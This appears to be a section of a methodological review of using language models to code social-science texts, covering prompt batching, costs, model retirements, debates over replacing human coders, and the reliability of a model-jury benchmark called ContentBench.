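Haman sent each post in its own request. A researcher who coded 50,000 posts this way would pay for the same instructions 50,000 times. The usual alternative is to put several texts in each prompt, as a numbered list after the instructions. If the instructions take I tokens, each text takes T tokens and a prompt holds b texts, the input per text falls from I + T tokens to I/b + T.

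In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested how many tweets can go in one prompt before the labels get worse. They reused 3,962 of the tweets about content moderation from Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's study. Two trained research assistants had coded each tweet, and the team had settled their disagreements to produce the reference labels. Eight models from four companies coded the tweets for relevance, stance, topic and whether the writer saw moderation as a problem or a solution, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per prompt.

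For six of the eight models, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points between 1 and 100 tweets per prompt, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest, never losing more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets. At 250 or more tweets, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano lost 27 to 36 points and often returned answers that the team's software could not read. GPT-5 Nano began to get worse at only five tweets per prompt. Haman tested every model on one post at a time, so GPT-5 Mini's fifth place on ContentBench is weak evidence of how it would do with long lists.

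Pipal and colleagues also asked the models to code several variables in one prompt. Coding up to ten lowered scores by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5 Nano, while coding 25 lowered most models' scores by 1.6 to 6.1 points. To test whether prompt length caused the loss, the team padded a four-variable prompt with background text to the length of the 25-variable one. The models did as well with it as with the ordinary four-variable prompt, so the loss came from the extra coding work rather than the prompt's length.

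Coding 100,000 tweets on four variables takes 400,000 requests if each covers one tweet and one variable, but only 4,000 if each covers 25 tweets and all four variables. The team estimates that combining the two methods in this way would cut the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to under $50.

The saving on ContentBench would be smaller, because Haman's instructions are already short. Each prompt has about 295 input tokens, roughly 110 for an 80-word post and 185 for the instructions. Putting 25 posts in each prompt would cut the input to about 117 tokens per post. It wouldn't reduce the output, so the winner's cost would fall by just over half, from about $5.05 to $2.40. Pipal and colleagues saved more because their prompts included worked examples for every category and tweets are shorter than ContentBench posts.

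Grouping also means that a text's label can depend on the other texts in its group. Several models identified topics more accurately as the groups grew, possibly because seeing many tweets together helped them distinguish between topics. But shuffling the collection could also change some of the labels. Pipal and colleagues used a single shuffled order throughout, so they did not measure this effect. They also tested only short English tweets on one subject. Researchers who group texts should report the group size and rerun part of the collection in a different order.

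Pipal and colleagues argue that the error added by grouping texts is acceptable because it is smaller than the disagreement between the two human coders (6% to 21%). That comparison is a little generous, because the added error comes on top of the mistakes the model already makes with one text at a time.

### What a capable model costs in late 2026

The table shows what current small models would cost at ContentBench's token counts. The standard price of GPT-6 Luna comes from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the Gemini prices come from Google's August 2026 list. The discounted column uses Google's batch rate for the Gemini models and OpenAI's 40% discount on background requests with an eight-hour completion window for GPT-6 Luna.

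| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 50,000 posts, standard | 50,000 posts, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 / $0.40 | $1.58 | $0.79 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.60 | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $4.06 | $2.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $5.05 | $2.53 |

All these costs are for a model that returns only a label. If GPT-6 Luna wrote 100 tokens of reasoning before each answer, coding 50,000 posts would take another five million output tokens and cost $2.50 more. The same amount of reasoning would add $12.50 to the standard cost of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

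Newer models can cost more to use for coding. The price of Google's smallest model rose from $0.075 per million input tokens in the 2.0 generation to $0.10 in the 2.5 generation and $0.30 in the 3.5 generation. The newer models may be much more capable, but a researcher sorting short posts into five categories may not need the extra ability.

Of the four models in the table, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a ContentBench score, 96.1%. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 Nano, which both scored badly. Luna may well be far better than either, but a new small model can score badly, as GPT-5 Nano did, so a researcher should test one before trusting it with a whole collection.

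Google has also started selling a model for this sort of work, Gemini Decision 1, which came out on 11 November 2026 according to the Google release notes collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. It makes yes-or-no and categorical decisions and uses no output tokens. Google describes the decisions as calibrated, which normally means a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If that holds for research texts, it would help researchers choose which posts to send to a human coder.

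### Which of the tested models still work

Google made six of the ten top-ranked models, and by December 2026 none of the six was available through Google's API under its original name. Google shut down Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ranks tenth, on 29 September 2025, the same month as Haman's tests. It withdrew the two preview versions in February and March 2026, and shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite on 1 June 2026.

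The winning model, a Google preview, was available for 145 days. When Google released it, Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Continuing to bring you our latest models* that the company did not intend to turn these versions into stable ones, and they recommended the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash to anyone who needed stability. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview.

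The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second with 99.6%, is no longer available either, but its removal is harder to notice. Since 1 December 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so a script that names the old model may still return labels, but they come from the new one. The two models have the same prices, so the change doesn't affect the bill.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still works, but since September Google has offered the 2.5 models only to customers who had used them before, so a new team probably couldn't repeat Haman's test of it. Access also depends on the platform. A user of Google's developer forum pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* that Google's cloud service listed the model for retirement on 20 October 2026, while the API documentation gave no date.

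OpenAI will retire GPT-4o-mini on 14 January 2027, a month after GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. It has also scheduled a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the baseline model, to shut down on 23 October 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on its developer forum. Haman does not specify which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo served as the baseline.

Open-weight models are safer in this respect because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it. Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick both scored 98.4%, but they need server hardware. Gemma 3 27B scored 97.1% and can run on a workstation with a powerful graphics card.

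### Repeating a study after its model has gone

After a model is retired, a second team can still check the original analysis if the researchers kept each text with its label. The team can recount the categories, rerun the statistics and have people recode a sample. But it can no longer give the same model new texts or test whether a different prompt would have changed the model's answers.

Human coders also leave, so content analysts have long written codebooks that new coders can follow. A second team can give the same codebook to a newer model, and similar results would make the finding look stronger than an exact rerun would. If the results differ, the team cannot easily tell which model is wrong. A hand-coded sample from the first study would help, because the team could score the new model against it.

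A small change of version can affect the results. The stable Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite disagreed with the jury on 39 posts, and the preview that Google released two months later disagreed on 6. At those rates, the stable version would disagree on about 1,950 of 50,000 similar posts, and the preview on about 300.

This is most dangerous in a study that runs for years. Suppose 10% of posts are sarcastic every year, and researchers replace a model that finds 95% of them with one that finds half. Ignoring false alarms, the measured share would fall from 9.5% to 5%, and people would seem to have become less sarcastic. To guard against this, researchers can code the same batch of texts with both models before they switch.

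Some researchers may switch models without knowing it. Google's general model name "gemini-flash-latest" always points to its newest Flash model. It pointed to ContentBench's winner in September 2025, to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. A team that used this name throughout the academic year would have used three different models. It would need to record the exact version and date of every run to know which model produced which labels.

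Newer models may also lack settings that earlier studies relied on. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and its instructions for moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite list the setting as removed. Researchers therefore can't use Haman's temperature of 0 on the model that now handles requests for the second-best coder on the leaderboard, and would have to code some of the texts twice to find out how much its labels vary.

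## Four views on replacing human coders

A model can code 50,000 posts for a few dollars, so researchers now argue mainly about whether they should use one. Some hold that capable models code as well as attentive people, and that a human label deserves no special authority when the two differ. Others insist that every study test its model on texts that people have coded. Researchers who work on measurement error add that a model can pass such a test and still distort a study's findings. Many qualitative researchers object that people come to understand their categories by coding, and would lose that chance even with a perfectly accurate model. Several researchers hold parts of more than one of these views.

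### The case against privileging human labels

When a model and a human coder label a text differently, researchers usually count the difference as the model's error. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the human coder may be wrong, or that the codebook may allow both labels. Trusting the human label made sense when automated methods mostly counted words, because people clearly understood texts better. It makes less sense if, as they report, recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and the same texts divide both.

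Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, used no human reference labels. GPT-4, crowd workers and three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields guessed US politicians' parties from single tweets, and Törnberg checked the guesses against the politicians' actual parties. GPT-4 was more accurate than the experts. For example, two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed that a Democrat had written a tweet praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and suggested a link to opposition to abortion. If the experts' majority vote had been the reference label, GPT-4's answer would have counted as an error.

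Törnberg warns that GPT-4's explanations of its decisions may be rationalisations after the fact, as people's may be. To critics who call models opaque, subjective and biased, Törnberg replies that human coders are "similarly black-boxed and subjective", and that social scientists have managed these problems in human coders with systematic procedures and reliability standards. On this view, models need similar standards of their own.

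Political scientists have extended the approach to whole documents. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), a post on the *American Journal of Political Science* website, describes a study in which models summarised what each party manifesto said about an issue and then scored the party's position on a scale. Paying experts to read every manifesto this closely would be too expensive, and word counts don't capture what the texts mean.

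Törnberg's design works only where someone can look up the answer. No public record shows whether a post is sarcastic or a speech is populist, so for most categories the argument depends on comparing models with people, and the choice of people matters. Nakamura and colleagues' three coders were not trained for the task, did no practice round and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information that the models lacked. This makes the comparison fair, but the shared understanding that a trained team develops is part of what a researcher pays for. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

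### GABRIEL, OpenAI's toolkit for researchers

In February 2026, OpenAI's economic research team released GABRIEL, a free Python library for measuring qualities of texts, images and recordings. A researcher describes a quality, such as how populist a speech is, in ordinary words. GABRIEL puts the description into a standard prompt, sends it to a GPT model with each text, and collects the answers in a spreadsheet. It can rate texts from 0 to 100 or, as in ContentBench, sort them into categories. In one example, a passage in which President Ulysses S. Grant listed the cotton gin, the steamship and the telegraph scored 86 for optimism about technology, while a passage by George W. Bush about individual freedom scored 0.

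*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) compares GABRIEL to the statistics program Stata. A researcher could run the same calculations without Stata, but the program makes them easier and more consistent. Likewise, GABRIEL contains no new model, and a researcher could do everything it does with GPT directly. The paper estimates that rating 240 State of the Union speeches on ten qualities costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with a person paid $15 an hour.

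The team tested GPT on more than 1,000 yes-or-no classification tasks from over 300 public, human-labelled datasets. The best models had a median accuracy of 85%, but accuracy at the tenth percentile was only around 50% or somewhat higher, close to chance. GPT therefore codes most tasks well but some very poorly, and a researcher with a new task does not know in advance how well it will do.

The paper also describes GPT as generally indistinguishable from individual human raters. To test this, the team compared how closely GPT's ratings followed the human average with how closely each person's ratings followed the average of the other raters. GPT-5 did better than individual people on 13 of 23 variables, worse on 3 and about the same on 7. But 21 of the 23 came from a database in which experts rate countries' political institutions year by year. For these, GPT was given a country and a year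 and answered from what it had learned in training, so it was not coding a text. On the two variables that did involve reading, GPT-5 did better than individual raters at rating the politeness of online messages and slightly worse at rating the formality of sentences.

Asirvatham and colleagues also tested whether GPT's ratings came from the text itself. A model's training data might have included a dataset's labels, or the model might infer a politician's views on climate from the politician's party. GPT predicted film scores from written reviews equally well when the reviews were published after its training data ended, which suggests that it was not relying on memory. To check for inference from other cues, the team removed the relevant content from texts and looked at whether the ratings weakened, as they should if GPT had been responding to that content. The team also rewrote the standard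 prompt in 100 styles, used each version on 300 speech excerpts, and concluded that the wording mattered little.

OpenAI funded this research and sells the models that GABRIEL uses. The library is free, but researchers pay OpenAI for every text they send to GPT through it. Hemanth Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Elliott Mokski worked there during the project. Andrei Shleifer is an economist at Harvard. The paper discloses these ties, which give other researchers good reason to repeat the tests, and they can do so because the code is public.

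Asirvatham and colleagues call GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in their cost table, high-performing. In ContentBench's independent test, it was among the weaker models, though Haman ran it with minimal reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling social science research*, lists validating the results among the jobs that remain with the researcher.

### Testing the model in every study

Pangakis and Wolken (2024) argue in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that this validation is what makes model coding responsible. They argue that good results elsewhere are weak evidence of how a model will do in a new study. Many of the best-known results come from public datasets that models may have seen in training, and a model can do well on one category and badly on another in the same collection of texts. They had GPT-4 repeat 27 coding tasks from published studies, using password-protected data. In a third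 of the tasks, it either missed more than half the relevant texts or produced more false alarms than correct finds.

They also have a more basic reason for requiring human labels. A category such as "hostile" or "populist" means what the researcher defines it to mean. A researcher who uses a model without checking it assumes that the model applies the same meaning, and only labels from people who understand the definition can test that assumption. This argument holds even if human coders are imperfect, which Pangakis and Wolken call inevitable.

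Their procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a codebook, and people use it to label a sample of texts.
2. The model labels 250 of the same texts with the codebook as its prompt.
3. The researcher studies the model's mistakes and revises the prompt.
4. The model labels another 1,000 human-coded texts, and its score on these decides whether it is good enough to use.

The last step needs fresh texts because a prompt that a researcher has adjusted to fit the first 250 can still work badly on the rest of the collection.

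Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, gives similar advice after comparing nine models on 34 political science tasks. Different models did best on different tasks, so a model's overall rank is a poor guide to choosing one. Hilbig suggests hand-coding 100 to 300 texts from the study and trying at least four models on them: a cheap commercial one, a leading commercial one and two that run on the researcher's own computer. A researcher following this advice would use ContentBench to choose which models to test, not simply adopt its top-ranked model.

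A sample of this size can establish overall accuracy fairly well. If a model labels 90% of 300 randomly chosen texts correctly, the margin of error is about three and a half percentage points. Estimates for rare categories are much less precise. If 5% of the texts are sarcastic, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and a model that finds 12 could have a true recall from 55% to 93%. Hilbig acknowledges that the benchmark does not show how large a sample researchers need to choose between models reliably.

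Researchers also disagree about how much the details of the setup matter. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (2026), McLaren, Cross and colleagues argue that political scientists have adopted models quickly but know little about how much these details affect the results. Lin and Zhang discuss both the risks and the promise of model coding in *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025). According to Haman, Lin and Zhang also want benchmarks designed around the questions social scientists ask, which is one of ContentBench's aims.

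### Errors that follow a pattern

A model's errors matter more when they fall unevenly across the groups a study compares. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 posts by economists and 1,000 by sociologists, and 200 in each group are sarcastic. A model finds 190 of the economists' sarcastic posts but only 150 of the sociologists', perhaps because their sarcasm is subtler, and makes no other mistakes. It labels 97% of all posts correctly, which would pass almost any test. But the researcher would report that 19% of economists' posts and 15% of sociologists' posts are sarcastic, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

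Errors like these can create a false difference, whereas random errors would mostly make a real one harder to detect. Coding more posts would not help, because the same pattern would recur and the false difference would look more certain. Checking the model against a hand-coded sample of 300 posts would turn up about nine errors, but a researcher who looked only at the overall score would not see that most of them concerned sociologists.

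This happened in real research when Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao used models to code interviews. According to Haman's summary, they found that the errors were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. They conclude that researchers need careful human coding to detect the problem. Egami and colleagues propose using a smaller hand-coded sample to statistically correct estimates based on the model's labels. In this view, researchers need the hand-coded sample for the analysis itself as well as for testing the model.

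Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Model Hacking* that a researcher's choice of model and prompt can also bias a study's results. A researcher might try five models, each of which passes a reasonable accuracy test, and report the one that supports the hypothesis. Someone who tried only one could get a misleading result by accident. Asirvatham and colleagues' finding that prompt wording hardly matters does not rule out this bias, because they compared different wordings of the same request, and changing the model can have a larger effect.

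Supporters of model coding accept much of this. Asirvatham and colleagues, for example, warn that model labels can bias a study's estimates unless researchers measure and correct the errors. Nakamura and colleagues prefer a different form of correction, which is to report a range of results that allows for more than one reading of a text. The usual methods assume that each text has one correct label and that human coders can supply it. If a text supports two readings, correcting the model's label towards the human one may only replace one defensible reading with another. This objection is reasonable for ambiguous texts, but it does not apply to the example above, where every post the model missed was clearly sarcastic.

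### What researchers learn by coding

The arguments so far concern coding as a way to produce labels. Fusaroli (2026) argues in *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* that coding is also how researchers work out what their categories mean. Researchers who read transcripts closely keep finding cases that the codebook does not cover, and they have to make a decision about the concept each time. A researcher who gives a model the codebook and collects the labels avoids this tedious work but learns nothing from it. An accuracy score does not measure this loss, since the labels may all be right.

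Fusaroli's notes come from a two-day workshop at Aarhus University in November 2026. Seventeen participants, most of them doctoral students and researchers, used models to code conversations that autistic and non-autistic children had with their caregivers. They were looking for conversational repair, the ways speakers deal with problems of hearing or understanding, such as asking "what?" or rephrasing a sentence.

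The workshop used models to make the researchers think harder about repair. Fusaroli describes a model that applies a codebook literally as a "good sparring partner". When its label differs from an expert's, the cause may be a rule that the experts follow but never wrote down, a gap in the codebook, or a passage that nobody could classify with certainty. For example, in a study of comments on research, a model might label a friend's affectionate teasing as sarcastic critique. The researcher would then have to decide whether teasing counts as criticism, which the codebook should have specified from the start.

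Fusaroli leaves coding at scale until last. Once researchers know where a model goes wrong, they can build its errors into their statistics, which is close to what Egami and colleagues recommend. The workshop also overlaps with Nakamura and colleagues' advice to use disagreements between models to find weak points in a codebook. The main difference is that Nakamura and colleagues want a codebook clear enough for models to apply to the whole collection, while Fusaroli cares most about what researchers learn along the way.

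Some qualitative researchers go further and question whether coders should aim to agree at all. Haman cites O'Connor and Joffe's account of this debate over intercoder reliability. In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the analysis consists of working closely with the material, and researchers expect their own background to shape what they see. Two researchers who find different themes in the same interviews have not necessarily made a mistake. On this view, kappa is the wrong way to assess a second coder, whether that coder is a person or a model.

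*From bullshit to friction* supports the view that models cannot do this kind of work, because the work requires researchers to question their own assumptions and circumstances. *Uses and Misuses of Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* separates tools that extend a researcher's analysis from tools that replace it, and warns that the field has no agreed way to interpret model-assisted coding. A researcher who finds a model's labels convincing may have independent confirmation of the analysis, or only a fluent version of what they already believed.

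Other researchers are trying to automate the whole process. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes systems for grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a codebook. One of these systems, LOGOS, reportedly reached 80.4% alignment with codebooks written by experts. This would impress someone who wants a usable codebook, but it would not answer Fusaroli's objection, because the researcher would receive the categories without having worked them out.

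The objection is strongest while researchers are still developing their categories. It is weaker for a study with a settled codebook and 50,000 posts, where a lead researcher would traditionally have paid students to do most of the reading. Students bring difficult cases back to the lead researcher, but if a model returns only labels, someone has to examine its disagreements to find those cases. Some teams therefore develop and revise the codebook by hand and use a model only for the final coding. ContentBench can inform only that last stage, because its codebook was fixed from the start and Haman discarded the posts on which the jury disagreed, which are the ones Fusaroli would most want to discuss.

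### Haman's position and open questions

Haman presents ContentBench as initial evidence on whether models can replace human coders, calls the findings "preliminary but notable", and treats replacement as a question for a series of benchmarks, some of them with human reference labels. Haman is closest to the supporters of model coding in arguing that earlier failures, often with GPT-3.5 Turbo, may no longer apply. But Haman also says that high agreement is not sufficient and that model coding needs equivalents of the checks developed for human coders.

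The paper ends with questions for other researchers, including whether a published study may ever rely on model coding alone, and whether the answer depends on the research question or the coding scheme. Even the strongest supporters of models do not recommend relying on them without any checks. Törnberg calls validation for each task essential, and Nakamura and colleagues want researchers to code a small random sample themselves, mainly to test the codebook.

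Studies describe their models, prompts and checks inconsistently, so Haman also asks what a methods section should report. Baumann and colleagues' argument suggests that it should give the model version, prompt, settings and dates, and also list every other model and prompt the team tried, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the reported result was one of many.

If published findings turn out to rest on a model's biased labels, the authors should probably take responsibility, as they already do for the mistakes of student assistants. Correcting the findings may be harder if the model has since changed or disappeared.

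Haman's last question is about training students, who have traditionally learned content analysis by coding. If models take over that work, fewer people may learn to write a good codebook or notice when a label is wrong. A department that stopped teaching coding would save money on labels but lose the means of checking them, because both the tests that Pangakis and Wolken call for and the corrections that Egami and colleagues propose depend on careful human coding.

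### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about three questions that evidence can help answer. One is what we can learn about a cheap model when its labels match the jury's, since the jurors may share mistakes that the model repeats.

Researchers also need to know how models compare with people on real texts, which are messier than posts written to fit a category. Nakamura and colleagues expect models to struggle mainly where people do. Pangakis and Wolken expect models to fail on some tasks that people handle well, and those failures are the reason to test the models every time.

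The remaining question is how often a good model's small errors change a study's conclusion. If they rarely do, testing the model on a few hundred texts may be enough for most projects, but if they often do, researchers will need to correct their estimates even when the model passes the test.

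## What agreement with a jury of models can show

A high score is only indirect evidence of correct coding, because nobody has yet measured how often the jury is right. If every jury label were correct, a model that matched 99.8% of them would have coded 99.8% of the posts correctly. Haman does not claim that they are all correct and describes them as "not objective truth but a high-consensus reference".

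### The posts that unanimity removes

Haman discarded every post on which the jurors disagreed. People would probably have disagreed about many of these posts too. In one comparison on real research texts, experts agreed on 93% of the texts where models agreed and on 60% of the rest.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much selecting items on which models agree can inflate the models' measured accuracy. Nine models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people. The models all agreed on 319 pairs, and on those they matched the most common human label 90.9% of the time. On the other 681 pairs, their majority vote matched it only 63.1% of the time. A benchmark made from the 319 pairs would leave out most of the models' mistakes.

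The jury's unanimity rule excluded only 18 candidates from ContentBench's core split. Most of the selection came from Haman's request for perfect examples, but the effect on the score is similar. Suppose a model correctly codes 99% of clear posts and 70% of borderline ones. It would be right about 93% of the time in a collection where a fifth of the posts are borderline, but its ContentBench score would reflect only its 99% accuracy on clear posts.

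Haman accepts this and limits the results to "clearly classifiable cases". Leaving out ambiguous posts also reduces the problem of testing models against wrong labels. Haman cites simulations from *In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that validating automated coding against imperfect human labels carries a substantial risk of wrong conclusions. If human coders mislabel 5% of the texts, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that repeats the coders' mistakes scores higher. A jury of models distorts scores in the same way if it makes mistakes of its own.

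*Whose truth is it anyway* raises a more basic objection, disputing the assumptions that a text has one correct interpretation and that consensus among coders guarantees a valid one. The objection matters a great deal for real comments, whose meaning may depend on the reader. It matters less for ContentBench's sarcastic posts, because Haman asked for sarcasm and it is hard to see why anyone would sincerely celebrate a gain of 0.8 points out of 100.

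### How three votes can amount to fewer

A unanimity rule filters out most mistakes that jurors make independently. Suppose three jurors each decide whether a post is sarcastic or sincere, and each gets 5% of posts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about the same post is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. A set of 1,000 posts would probably contain no wrong unanimous labels.

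Models trained on similar text may misread the same posts, however. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. A simple way to represent it is to assume that the jurors act as one on a share ρ of the posts, all right or all wrong, and err independently on the rest. If each juror's error rate is e, the probability that all three are wrong is

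ρe + (1 − ρ)e³.

The table applies this formula to jurors who are each wrong 5% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Posts per 1,000 with all three jurors wrong | Posts with a unanimous label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 93% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a unanimous wrong label is 200 times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. Other ways of modelling the same correlation give somewhat lower figures, but still more than 100 times.

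Shared mistakes also make the jury agree more often, so ContentBench's 96.5% unanimity does not show that the jurors are accurate. If their errors were independent, jurors who disagree on 3.5% of posts would each be wrong about 1.2% of the time, and they would almost never all be wrong together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, each would be wrong about 2.4% of the time, and the core split would contain about six wrong labels.

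If the same rate held for all 1,000 posts, about 12 labels would be wrong. A person who read every post correctly would score 98.8% and rank sixth, behind five low-cost models that made some of the same mistakes as the jury. Errors on this scale could easily change the order at the top of the leaderboard, but they could not explain GPT-5 Nano's score of 40.5%. ContentBench is therefore much better at telling good coders of these posts from bad ones than at ranking the good ones.

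### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation between the errors of ContentBench's jurors is unknown, because measuring it would require correct labels from another source. Researchers usually find a high correlation when they measure it for similar models on other tasks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models was right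 on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a panel much like ContentBench's jury, with one strong model from each of three companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two answers to a question and was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

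The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Statisticians convert such a figure into an effective number of independent votes with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of voters. For three voters and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

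Kohli's sentence pairs are closer to content analysis. The nine models received one short prompt at a temperature of 0 and returned a one-word label, much as ContentBench's jurors did. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also a ContentBench juror. Its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.52 with those of GPT-4o, and the correlation between Claude and GPT-4o was 0.59. These three models were also equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Asking all nine models to reason before answering raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, so using reasoning models as jurors does not make ContentBench's votes more independent.

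When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been 0.02%. ContentBench's labels are probably wrong much less often than 9.1% of the time, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people had disagreed on, whereas Haman asked for clear examples. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the correlation between the models' errors was about 0.3. With that correlation, the core split would contain two or three wrong labels instead of six.

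ContentBench's results include two cases of shared error, the sarcastic posts about mindfulness and micro-gestures. If the jury is right about these posts, a vote among the 59 tested models would have given the wrong answer on both, by about four to one.

A more varied jury might help, but choosing models from different companies is not enough. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement (2026)* reports that mixing model families does not make errors independent when the models share a prompt, as ContentBench's jurors did. Varying the prompt style made no clear difference in Hossain and colleagues' main test.

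Pairing strong models with weaker open-weight ones worked better, with an average error correlation of only 0.07. But ContentBench would lose this advantage under a unanimity rule, because a weak juror that read sarcasm as praise would exclude most of the sarcastic posts, the cases that best separate the models. People would be more useful as additional jurors. They share mistakes too, but Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent votes, while the nine models were worth only about two.

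### Whether the jury helped Google's models

Google and OpenAI models wrote the posts and made up two of the three jury members. Google also made six of the ten top-ranked models. A Gemini Flash model might have done well partly because it classifies posts the way Gemini 2.5 Pro does.

Studies in which models rate answers give some reason to suspect that models favor their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)*, models ranked their own answers to medical questions, and those from their own family, higher than outside models did. Showing them who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so the bias hardly depends on knowing the writer's name. *Play Favorites (2025)* found that GPT and Claude models favored family members, but Llama and Mistral models did not. *Preference Leakage (2025)* studied judges rating models trained on text from a separate generator. The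 average bias score was 8.9% when the judge and generator came from the same series and 2.8% when they did not.

ContentBench's jurors could not favour answers from models in their own families, because they never saw the tested models' answers. The benchmark only checked whether each tested model's label matched the jury's. A model from a juror's family could gain an advantage only by sharing the jury's mistakes or by finding text written by its own family easier to understand.

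*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects by comparing seven models' scores on tests they had written and labelled themselves with their scores on tests made by people. On their own tests, the models gained about 10% of the average model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Repeating their own labelling mistakes accounted for 67% of the gain in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while familiar writing style accounted for 15% and 9%.

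*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves (2025)* warns that biases may compound when the same model writes a test and evaluates the answers, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did in ContentBench. However, a mistake by Gemini could become a label only if GPT-5 and Claude also made it. This requirement should weaken the largest effect that Yuan and colleagues found, but it does not remove mistakes that all three models make.

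The leaderboard is also evidence against a large advantage for models that share a developer with a jury model. GLM 4 32B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick all scored above 98%, although their developers had no model on the jury. Llama 4 Maverick recognised all 500 posts in the hard-sarcasm split, and Qwen3 235B missed one. OpenAI and Google did have models on the jury, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 Nano missed most of these posts, and Google's Gemma 3 4B recognised only five.

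A smaller advantage is still possible. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 89.0%, while the other models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 39.5% and 69.4%. Google may have trained its model better, or the model may have benefited from resembling Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Who Judges Matters (2026)* describes the same difficulty in panels of model judges, where a preference for one model family can look like a difference in quality.

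Haman could test this by scoring the GPT-5 posts and the Gemini 2.5 Pro posts separately. If Google's models beat GLM and Qwen by more on the Gemini posts than on the GPT-5 posts, familiarity with Gemini's writing would be a likely reason. This test would not detect mistakes that the models share with the jury. The leaderboard also cannot show whether Anthropic's models would benefit, because it includes none of them.

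Kim and colleagues' results suggest that coming from the same company matters less than general similarity between models. Two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2 to 7 percentage points more often than comparable pairs from different companies, which is a small increase given how often models give the same wrong answer anyway.

They also found that when one model's answers serve as the answer key, less accurate models look better than they are, because the key counts shared mistakes as correct. Models more accurate than the key look worse than they are. ContentBench's jury is now more than a year old, so a newer model that correctly labeled a post all three jurors got wrong would lose a point.

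### The missing human baseline

Haman has not measured how well human experts code the posts. Many other benchmarks have the same gap; *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline. The gap is more serious in ContentBench than in most benchmarks because ContentBench is meant to inform decisions about replacing people.

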